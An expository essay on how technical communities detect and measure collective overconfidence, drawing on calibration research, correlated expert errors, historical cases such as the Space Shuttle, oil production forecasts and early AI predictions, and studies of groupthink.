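# How technical communities detect collective overconfidence about their own projects

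## What collective overconfidence is and how it can be measured

Collective overconfidence occurs when the members of a research community, a branch of engineering or an industry share a belief about their own work and hold it with more certainty than the outcomes later justify. The belief may concern whether a method will work, what a project will cost, when it will finish or how safe the result will be. Psychologists have studied overconfidence in individuals for decades, mostly with quizzes and forecasts that they can check against known answers. Meteorologists, engineers and risk analysts met the same problem in practice because their work requires numerical estimates of future events. Organisations now try to correct overconfidence by forecasting from the record of similar projects, rehearsing failure, appointing critics, scoring predictions or bringing in outside reviewers. Judging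 whether these remedies work requires a definition of collective overconfidence that an outsider could check against a record.

### Three errors under one name

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) found that psychologists had been using "overconfidence" to mean three different things. Overestimation means overrating one's own performance, as when a student who got three quiz questions right believes she got five. Overplacement means ranking oneself too high relative to others. Overprecision means being too certain of an answer, which in practice produces uncertainty ranges that are too narrow. By their count, about 64% of the empirical studies examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement, and researchers routinely assumed that all three had the same cause.

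Moore and Healy had 82 participants each take eighteen ten-question trivia quizzes, some easy and some hard, and estimate their own scores and another participant's. On the hard quizzes, people scored 0.71 on average and believed they had scored 1.50. On the easy ones, they scored 8.86 and believed they had scored 8.64. They therefore overestimated their scores on the hard quizzes and underestimated them on the easy ones. In the studies Moore and Healy review, overplacement follows the opposite pattern, with people ranking themselves too high on easy tasks and too low on hard ones.

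In their explanation, people can overestimate their scores without being vain. Someone who expects to score five on a quiz, but then has a vague feeling that she got almost nothing right, will reasonably guess a score in between. If the quiz was hard, that guess is too high. She knows even less about other people's scores, so her guess about them stays closer to five, and she concludes that they beat her. Trying to build something beyond what anyone has built before resembles taking a hard quiz, so overestimation is the error to expect there, although students answering trivia questions are weak evidence about engineers.

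Overprecision is the most persistent of the three. Moore and Healy found reversals of the other two throughout the literature but hardly any of this one, and they concede that their theory explains little about when it occurs. Overprecision can also be pessimistic, as when a person is far too sure that she did badly. Similarly, a field can be 95% sure that a technique will not work within ten years and then see it work in three, a mistake that many experts have made about progress in AI. Because a pessimistic field can be just as overconfident as a hopeful one, collective overconfidence is broader than optimism bias, the systematic tendency to expect better outcomes for one's own plans than similar plans have had.

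### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose an engineer gives twenty ranges for costs, dates and test results, and says she is 90% sure that each will contain the true value. If she is well calibrated, about eighteen will. If only twelve do, her 90% ranges contain the true value just 60% of the time, and she is overprecise, whether the other eight values fall above or below her ranges.

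Bad luck is unlikely to explain that record. A well-calibrated person whose misses are independent would do that badly about once in 2,400 such sets. Sixteen hits would be much weaker evidence, since the same person would get sixteen or fewer about 13% of the time. But if one event, such as a supplier's bankruptcy, caused all eight misses, the record contains far fewer than twenty independent observations.

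Experiments find roughly twelve out of twenty. Soll, Palley and colleagues write in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that 90% ranges contain the truth as little as half the time, and Moore and Healy put the usual figure below half.

Ranges suit quantities. For events that either happen or do not, the standard measure goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its common form the Brier score is

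B = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated for event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% costs 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, and anyone can score 0.25 by answering 50% to everything.

The square matters. If events of some kind happen with frequency q, and a forecaster always gives them probability p, her average score will be

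q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can reduce the first term only by learning to tell the events apart. The second term measures miscalibration and vanishes only when p equals q, so her best policy is to state what she believes. An engineer who says 90% about things that happen 60% of the time will average 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% every time. Moore and Healy paid their participants by a similar quadratic rule so that they would expect to earn the most by answering honestly.

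A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which projects are more likely to succeed. If three of ten projects will succeed, a forecaster who gives each a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated. So is one who gives five of them 60% and the other five zero, provided all three successes are in the first group. The first forecaster has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second 0.12 (lower is better), because only the second separated the promising projects from the hopeless ones. A field that predicts the average success rate for every project is no longer overconfident, but its forecasts don't help it decide which projects to stop.

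### Why many agreeing experts can be wrong together

If a hundred colleagues agree, it is tempting to treat their agreement as a hundred pieces of evidence. How much it is worth depends on how their errors are related. Let n judges each estimate the same quantity, with errors of equal variance σ² and a correlation r between the errors of any two of them. The error of their average then has the variance

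σ² · [r + (1 − r)/n]

The second part shrinks as judges join. The first does not. Setting the whole expression equal to σ²/m, the variance for m independent judges, gives the effective number of independent judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) calculates how many independent estimates would be as informative as a group of correlated ones. If the errors of any two colleagues have correlation r = 0.5, a hundred colleagues' estimates are about as informative as two independent ones. Adding more colleagues can never raise the equivalent number above 1/r.

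| Correlation between errors | 10 judges count for | 100 judges count for | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The judges cannot detect this from their own answers, because the spread of those answers reflects only the errors they do not share. With a hundred judges and r = 0.5, someone who relied on that spread would think the average about ten times more precise than it is. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) makes the same point about growing panels. Twelve reviewers whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduce bias only as much as 1.1 reviewers with independent biases would, while their random noise falls to 0.29 of one reviewer's. The panel becomes more confident but stays almost as biased as any one member. A bias that every possible judge holds is worse, because neither choosing different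 judges nor averaging more answers reduces it.

Experts can make the same errors in good faith because they read the same data, trained in the same places and use the same methods. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modelled how such overlap produces correlated opinions and found that correlation among the pieces of evidence plays the largest role. Two engineers may weigh five test results differently and still reach the same conclusion because the results are correlated with each other. The correlations between experts that Broomell and Budescu collected from earlier studies are high: 0.60 among managers and sales staff forecasting pages at *Time* magazine, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling.

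Those figures overstate the problem because they compare judgements rather than errors, and experts who are all correct also agree. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) measured errors using 40 panels in which 698 experts had given probability ranges for quantities that later became known. Cooke recorded where each true value fell in each expert's stated distribution, then correlated these positions between experts. The mean correlation was 0.39. At that correlation, the formula, which fits this measure only roughly, makes a panel of seventeen worth a little over two independent experts.

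Language models show the same pattern, and their errors are easy to count item by item. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine since-superseded models from seven families decide whether one short text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of a hundred people. Across 1,000 items, the errors of any two models correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent. The panel as a whole scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%.

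*Odds Law* (2026) proves that majority voting still converges on the truth when voters' errors are correlated, as long as whatever the voters share only adds noise and never pushes the typical voter below an even chance of being right. If some shared circumstance can push the whole group below chance, the error rate stays above a certain level no matter how many voters are added. In a technical field, that circumstance might be a flawed instrument that everyone uses or an assumption that every textbook repeats. Finding it takes a person or a test that does not rely on the same instrument or assumption.

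### Whose error it is, and whether it is one

A forecast can fail because of an honest mistake or because of strategic misrepresentation, which means presenting a plan as cheaper, safer or faster than the planners believe it is. Researchers have alleged such misrepresentation in the budgets of large infrastructure projects. Honest mistakes and misrepresentation look identical in a table of forecasts and outcomes. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the planners believed at the time, such as internal estimates that differ from the published ones, or the odds they would accept when betting their own money. The remedy depends on the cause, because better forecasting methods do little when planners already know the right number but have a reason to publish a different one.

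One project's error also differs from an error shared by a field. If one bridge costs twice its budget, its builders misjudged it, but if builders in many countries, working for different firms, each give 90% odds of staying within budget and most of them overrun, the field shares the error. Individual errors fall in both directions and largely cancel when averaged across projects, so an error that remains in the average is collective.

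Selection complicates this test. Suppose a funder receives ten equally good proposals with random but unbiased errors in their estimates, and picks the one that promises most. Arbuzov explains that the winner tends to be the proposal with the largest error in its own favour. With ten proposals, the winning estimate will exceed the truth by about one and a half standard deviations of the error on average. A record of only funded projects can therefore make a field look overconfident even when the average applicant was unbiased. The funder who took the winning estimate at face value was still miscalibrated, but the remedy is to discount that estimate rather than to ask applicants to be less optimistic.

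Nearly everyone in a field may agree because the evidence is good. Structural engineers, for example, agree about how steel beams bend, and outcomes justify both their agreement and their confidence. In Cooke's expert panels, agreement within a panel did not predict how well the panel performed, so overconfidence cannot be diagnosed by counting how many people agree. Experts who agreed most with their colleagues about which ranges would contain the true value tended to be more accurate than the others on panels that were accurate overall, and less accurate on panels that were not.

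In the second case, a bold project fails after its team gave it a 30% chance of success. The failure does not show that the team was overconfident. Projects with a 30% chance fail seven times in ten, and a funder may still have good reason to back them if success would be valuable enough. One failure is almost no evidence about whether 30% was the right estimate. The results of ten such projects would be better evidence, since the chance that all ten fail is under 3% if the estimates are right and the projects are independent. If the team had instead told its funders that success was nearly certain while privately putting the odds at 30%, it would have misrepresented the plan. If it had believed success was nearly certain, the failure would count against it, though one failure would still be limited evidence.

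### What counts as a correction

People who promote a remedy for overconfidence offer four kinds of evidence. The remedy may lead a team to find more objections to its plan. It may lower the confidence that the team states. It may make the team's judgements more accurate, as measured by calibration or the Brier score. Or it may lead the team to delay a launch or drop a project when the outcomes show that this was the right decision. Only the last two are measured correction, meaning a change toward accuracy shown by comparing judgements with outcomes, either before and after the remedy or with and without it. A longer list of objections may contain only trivial ones, and a team may write them all down and still proceed as planned.

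Lowering confidence can make calibration worse. Moore and Healy's participants already underestimated their own performance on easy quizzes, so lower confidence would have made their estimates less accurate. Similarly, if something happens 90% of the time, lowering the forecast from 80% to 60% raises the Brier score's penalty for miscalibration from 0.01 to 0.09. In a field that is too sure a technology will fail, a more hopeful forecaster may be more accurate.

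Apparent gains in accuracy also need checking. Earlier researchers had found that people gave wider ranges, which held the truth more often, if they first spread their probability over all the possible outcomes instead of naming a 90% range directly. In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) suspected that the way confidence was measured had produced this result. Someone asked to spread her probability over eight boxes may feel obliged to put a little in each, including boxes she thinks impossible, and the range computed from her answers will widen although her belief has not changed. Hu and Simmons ran ten preregistered experiments in which people predicted football scores or other people's preferences. Only some participants filled in the boxes, but all of them then rated their confidence on the same scales, and in one experiment they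 could also bet on their predictions. Hu and Simmons expected to confirm the earlier finding, but filling in the boxes sometimes made no difference and usually made people more confident, apparently because the exercise reinforced what they already believed.

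## How far technical communities have misjudged their own work

Physicists publish an uncertainty with nearly every value they measure, and later experiments with better instruments show how large the error was. Their published values are therefore one of the longest records of technical judgement that an outsider can check. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2012, first published in 1986), Henrion and Fischhoff counted how often more accurate later values fell outside the ranges given for older ones. The blog Overcoming Bias reports their main figures. For 306 particle properties, 7% of the later values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. In seven smaller sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the miss rate ran from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

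Physicists underestimated their error in the speed of light even though several laboratories had measured it. Between 1935 and 1941, their measurements converged on a value 17 km/s below the one accepted today, yet the value Raymond Birge recommended in 1941 had a stated uncertainty of only 4 km/s. The Particle Data Group (2016), which compiles the standard tables of particle properties, partly corrects for this kind of overconfidence. When measurements disagree by more than their stated errors allow, the group multiplies the error of the average by a "scale factor". This does not account for an error that all the laboratories share, because the factor grows only when their results disagree.

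The same problem appears well outside fundamental physics. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, from nuclear and particle physics, and from comparisons between laboratories in fields ranging from chemistry to toxicology. If errors followed a bell curve, two results would disagree by five standard deviations about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Bailey found such disagreements up to 100,000 times more often, reaching several in every hundred comparisons.

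Better measurement does not by itself cure overconfidence. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, followed successive measurements of how long a free neutron survives. The values moved closer to the modern one, but the stated uncertainties shrank just as fast, so the errors stayed as large relative to those uncertainties. Shlyakhter found a purer case of overprecision, or stating ranges that are too narrow, in US government projections of energy production and use in 1990. The projections were too high about as often as too low, so they showed no general optimism. Yet for roughly a quarter of the figures, the error was more than a hundred times the standard deviation that Shlyakhter inferred from the published range. He excluded those figures from the analysis because the forecasters' model could not explain such large errors.

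Some readers of Overcoming Bias defended the physicists by suggesting that journals might favour surprising values, which would make published ranges look too narrow even if every team had calculated its own correctly. Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote the post, replied that nearly all results in this part of physics get published. Readers also argued that nobody can calculate a systematic error, such as a fault in the instrument, from the data it distorts. Hanson accepted that this is difficult, but said it excuses individual errors and not a persistent bias, because physicists who know the record could widen their ranges to match it. Wider ranges would be right on average, but they wouldn't show which experiment has the hidden fault, and they would make the sound results less informative.

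### Rockets and reactors

Engineers have far fewer outcomes to learn from when the event is a rare disaster. The US space shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two shuttles with their crews, Challenger on the 25th flight in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman collected estimates from people at NASA of the chance of such a loss. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and management at 1 in 100,000. The chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been about 39% at the engineers' figure and less than one in a million at the managers' figure.

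NASA had better evidence available. Its range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs and considered 1 in 1,000 unattainable. Each shuttle used two such rockets. NASA officials answered that the rockets in the count had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

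Engineers also disagreed among themselves. Those at Rocketdyne, which made the shuttle's main engines, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of engine failure, while NASA's own engineers at the Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300. Management again said 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. The main engines never destroyed a shuttle. That would be expected at 1 in 10,000, but it would also happen about 64% of the time at 1 in 300, so even the full flight record is not enough to tell which group of engineers was right.

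NASA's *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) estimated the shuttle's risk at earlier dates by applying the agency's final risk model, which drew on thirty years of flights. The estimated risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and then dropped in steps after the accidents revealed them. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives Hamlin's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. If that is right, the engineers Feynman praised also underestimated the risk, by a factor of about eight.

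A more careful analysis at the time would not have closed the gap. Benjamin and colleagues removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents and recalculated the risk. They found that the true risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed study could then have predicted. Such studies add up the probabilities of the accidents that analysts can think of, and the other four-fifths of the risk came from accidents that they had overlooked or thought minor. These estimates benefit from hindsight. A risk near 1 in 12 per flight also implies about two losses in the first 25 flights. Only one occurred, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

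Cross and Vesely report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk analyses have also significantly underestimated how often new launch vehicles fail on early flights, because the analysts modelled a mature vehicle whose early faults engineers had already fixed.

The evidence on nuclear reactors is thinner. The first full risk study of US reactors, published in the 1970s, predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Benjamin and colleagues count three meltdowns worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), which is four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right for every country's reactors, the chance of three or more meltdowns would have been about 4%. This suggests that the prediction was too low, but it rests on very few events. Of the three accidents,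 only Fukushima was of a kind the study had covered. The study may therefore have estimated the risks it covered fairly well but left out most of the total risk.

### Forecasts that help a project win approval

Norway requires oil companies to give the government a forecast of yearly production when they decide to develop a field. Each forecast includes a mean, a low estimate with a 10% chance that production will fall below it, and a high estimate with a 10% chance that production will exceed it. Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues, in *Production Forecasting* (2020), obtained these confidential figures for 56 fields approved between 1995 and 2017. Production started 202 days late on average, so the researchers counted from each field's actual first year to remove the effect of the delay. They then compared total production over the first four years with the forecast.

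Thirty-two fields had forecasts complete enough for the full test. Production fell inside the 80% range in only 10 of them, or 31%. It fell short of the mean forecast in 27, and in 59% of the fields it fell below even the low estimate. About 30% of the fields produced less than half of the mean forecast. The companies were therefore too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. Forecasts outside Norway have also been optimistic. *Production Forecasting Optimism* cites a 2011 study by Nandurdikar and Wallace in which nearly 150 large projects delivered 75% of the production their planners had forecast.

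Two features of the Norwegian data make the companies look somewhat worse than they were. Early government guidelines did not specify what probabilities the low and high estimates should represent, so some companies may not have meant their range to cover 80% of outcomes. The sample also contains only fields that companies chose to develop. This selection, as in the example of the funder and the ten proposals, could explain part of the shortfall from the mean, but it seems unlikely that selection alone would put more than half the fields below their low estimates.

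During those 22 years, the number of papers on probabilistic production forecasting grew by more than 600% and the companies used the methods more, but their forecasts were no better at the end. The average shortfall was about half of the forecast in 1996, had disappeared by 2008, and was back to about half by 2017. The share of fields inside the 80% range did not improve either.

Bratvold and colleagues suspect that some of the optimism was deliberate. Forecasts were more inflated a few years after oil prices had been low. Projects needed higher promised production to look profitable at low prices, whereas honest error would not be expected to follow the price. The evidence is fragile because they compared prices with a smoothed curve, which makes neighbouring years look alike, and the link was strong only with a delay of two or three years. *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production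 Forecasting Bias*, a follow-up on 71 Norwegian forecasts, found that measurable features such as field size, reservoir complexity and the oil price did not explain the bias. It remains unclear how much of the companies' well-established error was strategic misrepresentation.

Software developers make a similar error over much shorter periods. *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014) reports that when developers are 90% sure that a range will contain the hours a job takes, it does so only 60% to 70% of the time. To look for the reason, *Better Sure Than Safe?* (Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, 2004) asked separate groups for ranges at confidence levels from 50% to 99%. The groups gave ranges of about the same width, so they were not calculating probabilities. The paper also suggests that managers reward ranges that are too narrow, since they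 tend to take a wide range as a sign that the developer lacks skill.

AI researchers overestimate their own papers' chances of acceptance. In *How Do Authors' Perceptions of Their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions and Peer-Review Decisions?* (2022), Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues asked authors who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, one of the largest AI conferences, how likely each paper was to be accepted. The median answer was 70%, but the conference accepted about 25%. If every author had said 70%, their average Brier score would have been 0.39 (lower is better), compared with 0.19 if every author had given the acceptance rate. This overconfidence was collective, because the conference could not have accepted most of the papers whose authors expected acceptance.

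The survey is useful because the authors had nothing to gain from a high answer, so they are unlikely to have misrepresented their views. But it measures only how well authors predict the conference's decisions. Reviewers also err, so an author can judge a paper's quality correctly and still mispredict the decision. When authors ranked two of their own papers, the conference's decisions contradicted the ranking about a third of the time. Co-authors ranking the same papers disagreed with each other about as often.

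### Early forecasts of artificial intelligence

AI's best-known forecasts come from its founders. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation.

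All these deadlines passed unmet. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for some sixty years. Machines did what the forecasters expected in chess and mathematics, but much later than they predicted. At least some of the optimism was sincere. In 1968 the AI pioneer John McCarthy bet the chess master David Levy that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and McCarthy lost the bet in 1978.

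Later writers repeat these quotations because the predictions failed, so the quotations are weak evidence about the field as a whole. When Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s, almost all thought that machines with adult human intelligence were at least twenty years away, and many said fifty years or more. Ordinary researchers were much more cautious than the famous ones. More recent forecasts have often underestimated AI progress.

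The same selection affects the study of overconfidence in general, because inquiries usually examine failures rather than projects that went well. Plous's chapter on overconfidence in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* opens with a Ukrainian minister who, two months before Chernobyl, put the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years. It then discusses Pearl Harbor and Challenger. Pessimistic errors also attract less attention. During the Apollo programme, a NASA analysis gave the Moon landings less than a 5% chance of success. The agency's head feared that such numbers could do "irreparable harm" and stopped the assessments, and six of the seven attempted landings then succeeded. The physics and oil studies are better evidence than any list of disasters because they started from whole sets of forecasts, including the successful ones.

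### Groups that judge well, and whether feedback explains it

Some groups, such as US weather forecasters, pass the same tests. They have given the public numerical chances of rain since the 1960s. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, examined almost 25,000 such forecasts made in Chicago over four years and found that it rained about as often as the forecasters said it would. Weather forecasts also became more accurate over the period in which the oil companies' forecasts did not improve. Bratvold and colleagues note that a seven-day forecast is now as good as a five-day forecast was 22 years earlier.

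The usual explanation is feedback. A weather forecaster makes a prediction every day, learns the result the next day, and works for an organisation that tracks forecast accuracy. An oil company waits years for the result, and Bratvold and colleagues point out that the industry kept improving its forecasting systems without procedures for checking how the forecasts turned out. Frequent feedback can also be uninformative. NASA's managers saw 24 shuttle flights return safely, but there is a 79% chance of that even if the risk of losing a shuttle is 1 in 100 per flight, so the record is only weak evidence that the risk is 1 in 100,000 instead.

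Software fits the explanation less well. Gruschke and Jørgensen (2008), in *The Role of Outcome Feedback in Improving the Uncertainty Assessment of Software Development Effort Estimates*, gave five student developers and ten professionals the kind of feedback that weather forecasters get. The developers estimated the effort a programming task would take and how uncertain they were, did the task, learned how far off they had been, and repeated the cycle. Most were overconfident at the start, and most remained so. Those who improved had worked out an explicit method for setting their ranges instead of relying on intuition, though a method did not guarantee improvement. Fifteen people are a small sample, but the result suggests that learners need some way to work out how much to widen their ranges after a miss.

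Intelligence analysts are the opposite exception, because they judge well with little feedback. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against events. The analysts were good at telling what would happen from what would not, and they were well calibrated. Their remaining error was mostly underconfidence, as events they called likely happened even more often than they had said. They were most underconfident on the harder questions, whereas Moore and Healy's quiz-takers overestimated themselves on hard ones. Yet analysts seldom see how often they were right, and many of their questions take months to resolve. Mandel and Barnes think the analysts were trying to be informative without overstating. An analyst who sounds too certain and is wrong must answer to the officials who relied on the report.

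Who bears the consequences of an error also matters in weather forecasting. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, studied a commercial broadcaster whose forecasters received the same daily feedback as the government's. Many of its forecasts were well calibrated, but overall it predicted rain too often. Viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine, which gives a broadcaster a reason to overstate the chance of rain.

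The meteorologists and analysts were not judging their own projects and gained nothing if it rained or a foreign government fell, whereas the oil companies wanted their fields approved and the developers wanted to look competent. The usual comparison between weather forecasters and engineers therefore mixes differences in feedback with differences in what the forecaster stands to gain. Separating the two would take a group that forecasts its own work and gets quick, scored results without any reward for optimism. The developers in Gruschke and Jørgensen's experiments came close to this, and most of them stayed overconfident. The NeurIPS authors also had no reason to exaggerate, and many had received decisions from earlier conferences. Those invited to review papers, who had presumably seen many rejections, were better calibrated than the rest but still expected far too much. Incentives and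 poor feedback both make overconfidence worse, but it persists in people who have no incentive to exaggerate and have had plenty of feedback.

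## Groupthink and rival explanations of shared error

On almost any large technical project, somebody has doubts. If the group is still overconfident, either the doubts never reached the decision-makers, or the decision-makers heard them and carried on. The best-known explanation of how this happens is groupthink, which the American psychologist Irving Janis proposed in 1971 after studying how presidents and their advisers made disastrous decisions. He thought members of a close group can want agreement so much that they stop judging the alternatives realistically.

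One of Janis's main examples in *Groupthink* was the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba by US-backed exiles in 1961. He recounts that the historian Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, wrote a memorandum strongly opposing the plan but kept nearly silent in the meetings. Kennedy's brother Robert privately told Schlesinger not to push his objections further. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, did not pass on warnings from three officials outside the group. At the most important meeting, Kennedy asked his advisers for their votes but did not call on Schlesinger. The group seemed unanimous, although Kennedy, Rusk and the defence secretary held widely differing assumptions about the plan.

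### Janis's chain of causes

Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out the theory as a causal chain:

1. Members of a cohesive group start to seek agreement for its own sake. This is likelier if they are cut off from outsiders, come from similar backgrounds, have no methodical procedure, follow a leader who promotes his own view, and are under stress.
2. Agreement-seeking produces eight symptoms: an illusion of invulnerability, shared rationalisations for ignoring warnings, belief in the group's own morality, stereotypes of opponents, pressure on dissenters, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, and "mindguards", members who shield the group from unwelcome information.
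3. The symptoms lead to defective procedure. Members consider few alternatives, neglect the risks of the one they prefer, consult few experts, favour evidence on their own side and make no contingency plans.
4. Defective procedure makes a bad outcome likelier.

Janis considered cohesion necessary but not sufficient for groupthink. He later insisted that a case counts as groupthink only if it shows practically all the symptoms, along with the conditions that produce them and the defects that follow.

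A chain this long is hard to test from end to end. If each of the four steps had a correlation of 0.5, and cohesion affected outcomes in no other way, cohesion and outcomes would correlate at only 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. A researcher would need around 2,000 groups to detect that connection reliably. Experimenters have used a few dozen, although they can create sharper contrasts than occur naturally. Examining the steps separately is therefore more informative.

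### Whether close groups suppress doubt

In the first laboratory test of groupthink, in 1977, Flowers gave four-person groups of students a case about a school with money problems and a possible teachers' strike. Some groups were made up of friends and others of strangers. Flowers trained some leaders to press their own solution and others to invite suggestions. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the facts, but groups of friends did not differ from groups of strangers.

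In 1984, Callaway and Esser falsely told some groups that their members were compatible and others that their members were incompatible. They also instructed some groups to consider every alternative fully. Neither step affected the quality of decisions or the amount of disagreement. They then sorted the groups by how cohesive the members said they had felt. Highly cohesive groups that had not been given the instruction disagreed least and made the worst decisions, as Janis would have predicted. But Callaway and Esser made this comparison only after the planned one had shown no effect, and it supported Janis on only one of their two tasks.

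In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser (1998) reviewed eleven laboratory studies, including his own, and concluded that they gave little support to the link between cohesion and groupthink. In several of them, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups. Janis had expected something like this, since people who feel accepted are less afraid of being punished for disagreeing. He thought groupthink happened instead when members came to believe what the group believed and so no longer had an objection to hold back. Experimenters who count objections cannot easily tell members who lost their doubts this way from members who never had any.

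Directive leaders had a much more consistent effect. Four experiments found that groups with directive leaders considered fewer options or shared less information, and a fifth gave mixed results. Aldag and Fuller point out that this is true almost by definition, because a leader who discourages open discussion will get less of it.

The experiments that came closest to producing groupthink appear in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), by Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues. The researchers asked 60 groups of three students to help a factory team that had fallen behind because an ageing worker named Joe could not keep up. To create cohesion, they gave half the groups names and had their members list what they had in common, while members of the other groups listed their differences. To create a threat, they filmed half the groups and said that if a group worked badly, its tape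 would be shown in training courses. Coders rated the solutions from 1 to 7. The usual answer, removing Joe from the line, earned 3, and having the workers swap places every hour earned 7.

| Average quality of solution | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Cohesive groups did worse under threat, as the theory predicts, but the difference in this experiment could have been due to chance. Groups with neither cohesion nor a threat did just as badly. Turner and colleagues then ran a second test of decisions with 41 cohesive groups. Those under no threat scored 3.66 on average, and those under threat scored 2.17. Other groups faced the same threat but worked with background music, which the researchers had told them would probably harm their performance. They averaged 3.68. Turner and colleagues concluded that threatened groups were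 protecting their image, and that having an excuse for failure freed them to work on the problem.

The groups therefore made bad decisions without showing most of the symptoms that were supposed to cause them. In the first experiment, members of cohesive groups reported less discomfort about raising objections, and members of threatened groups said they were less annoyed by dissent. Turner and colleagues note that people caught up in groupthink might not recognise it in themselves. That is plausible, but it means that questionnaires cannot establish whether the symptoms occurred.

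Historical cases give a similar result. Janis compared five failures with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. McCauley re-examined these cases in 1989 and found that every group, including those that decided well, had been cohesive and under external threat, so neither condition could explain the difference. Tetlock and colleagues (1992) studied ten cases. For each case, they sorted statements about group behaviour by how well they matched a historian's account, then compared the resulting profile with ideal types of groupthink and careful decision-making. The profiles matched Janis's classification of his seven cases. In a statistical model of Janis's proposed causal chain, faults of structure and procedure were strongly linked to agreement-seeking, while cohesion and stress were only weakly linked to it. But ten cases are few for such a model, and the historians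 already knew the outcomes when they wrote their accounts.

### From symptoms to bad outcomes

If the eight symptoms have a common cause, groups that show one of them should tend to show the others. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, tested this on 108 employees in 30 company teams that had each faced a real crisis in the past year. They measured six symptoms, which fell into two unrelated clusters. The first was pressure on dissenters, rationalisation and self-censorship, and teams with more of these reported worse procedure (a correlation of 0.44). The second was belief in the group's morality, unanimity and invulnerability, and teams with more of these beliefs reported better procedure and better performance (0.47).

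The teams rated their own performance, and people who remember a success probably also remember a united and confident team. Choi and Kim partly guarded against this by taking the two ratings from different members of each team, but those members all knew how the crisis had ended. The reported confidence may therefore be a result of the team's performance rather than a cause of it. The split between the clusters is harder to explain this way, and other questionnaire studies have also failed to find Janis's eight separate symptoms.

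An experiment by Park in 2000 covered more of the chain than any of these. Aldag (2022) reports in *Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?* that two of Park's 23 predictions held up and that seven relationships were significant in the opposite direction. With 23 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about one significant result, so the two successes mean little and the seven reversals are a problem for the theory.

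The final step, from defective procedure to bad outcomes, has better support. In 1987 Herek, Janis and Huth scored 19 international crises for procedural defects and found that crises with more defects had worse outcomes for US interests. Hindsight weakens this evidence too, since people who know that a decision failed tend to infer that it was made badly. There are also clear exceptions. According to Tetlock and colleagues, planners were fairly careful before the US attempts to rescue the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 and the hostages in Iran in 1980, but both missions ended badly.

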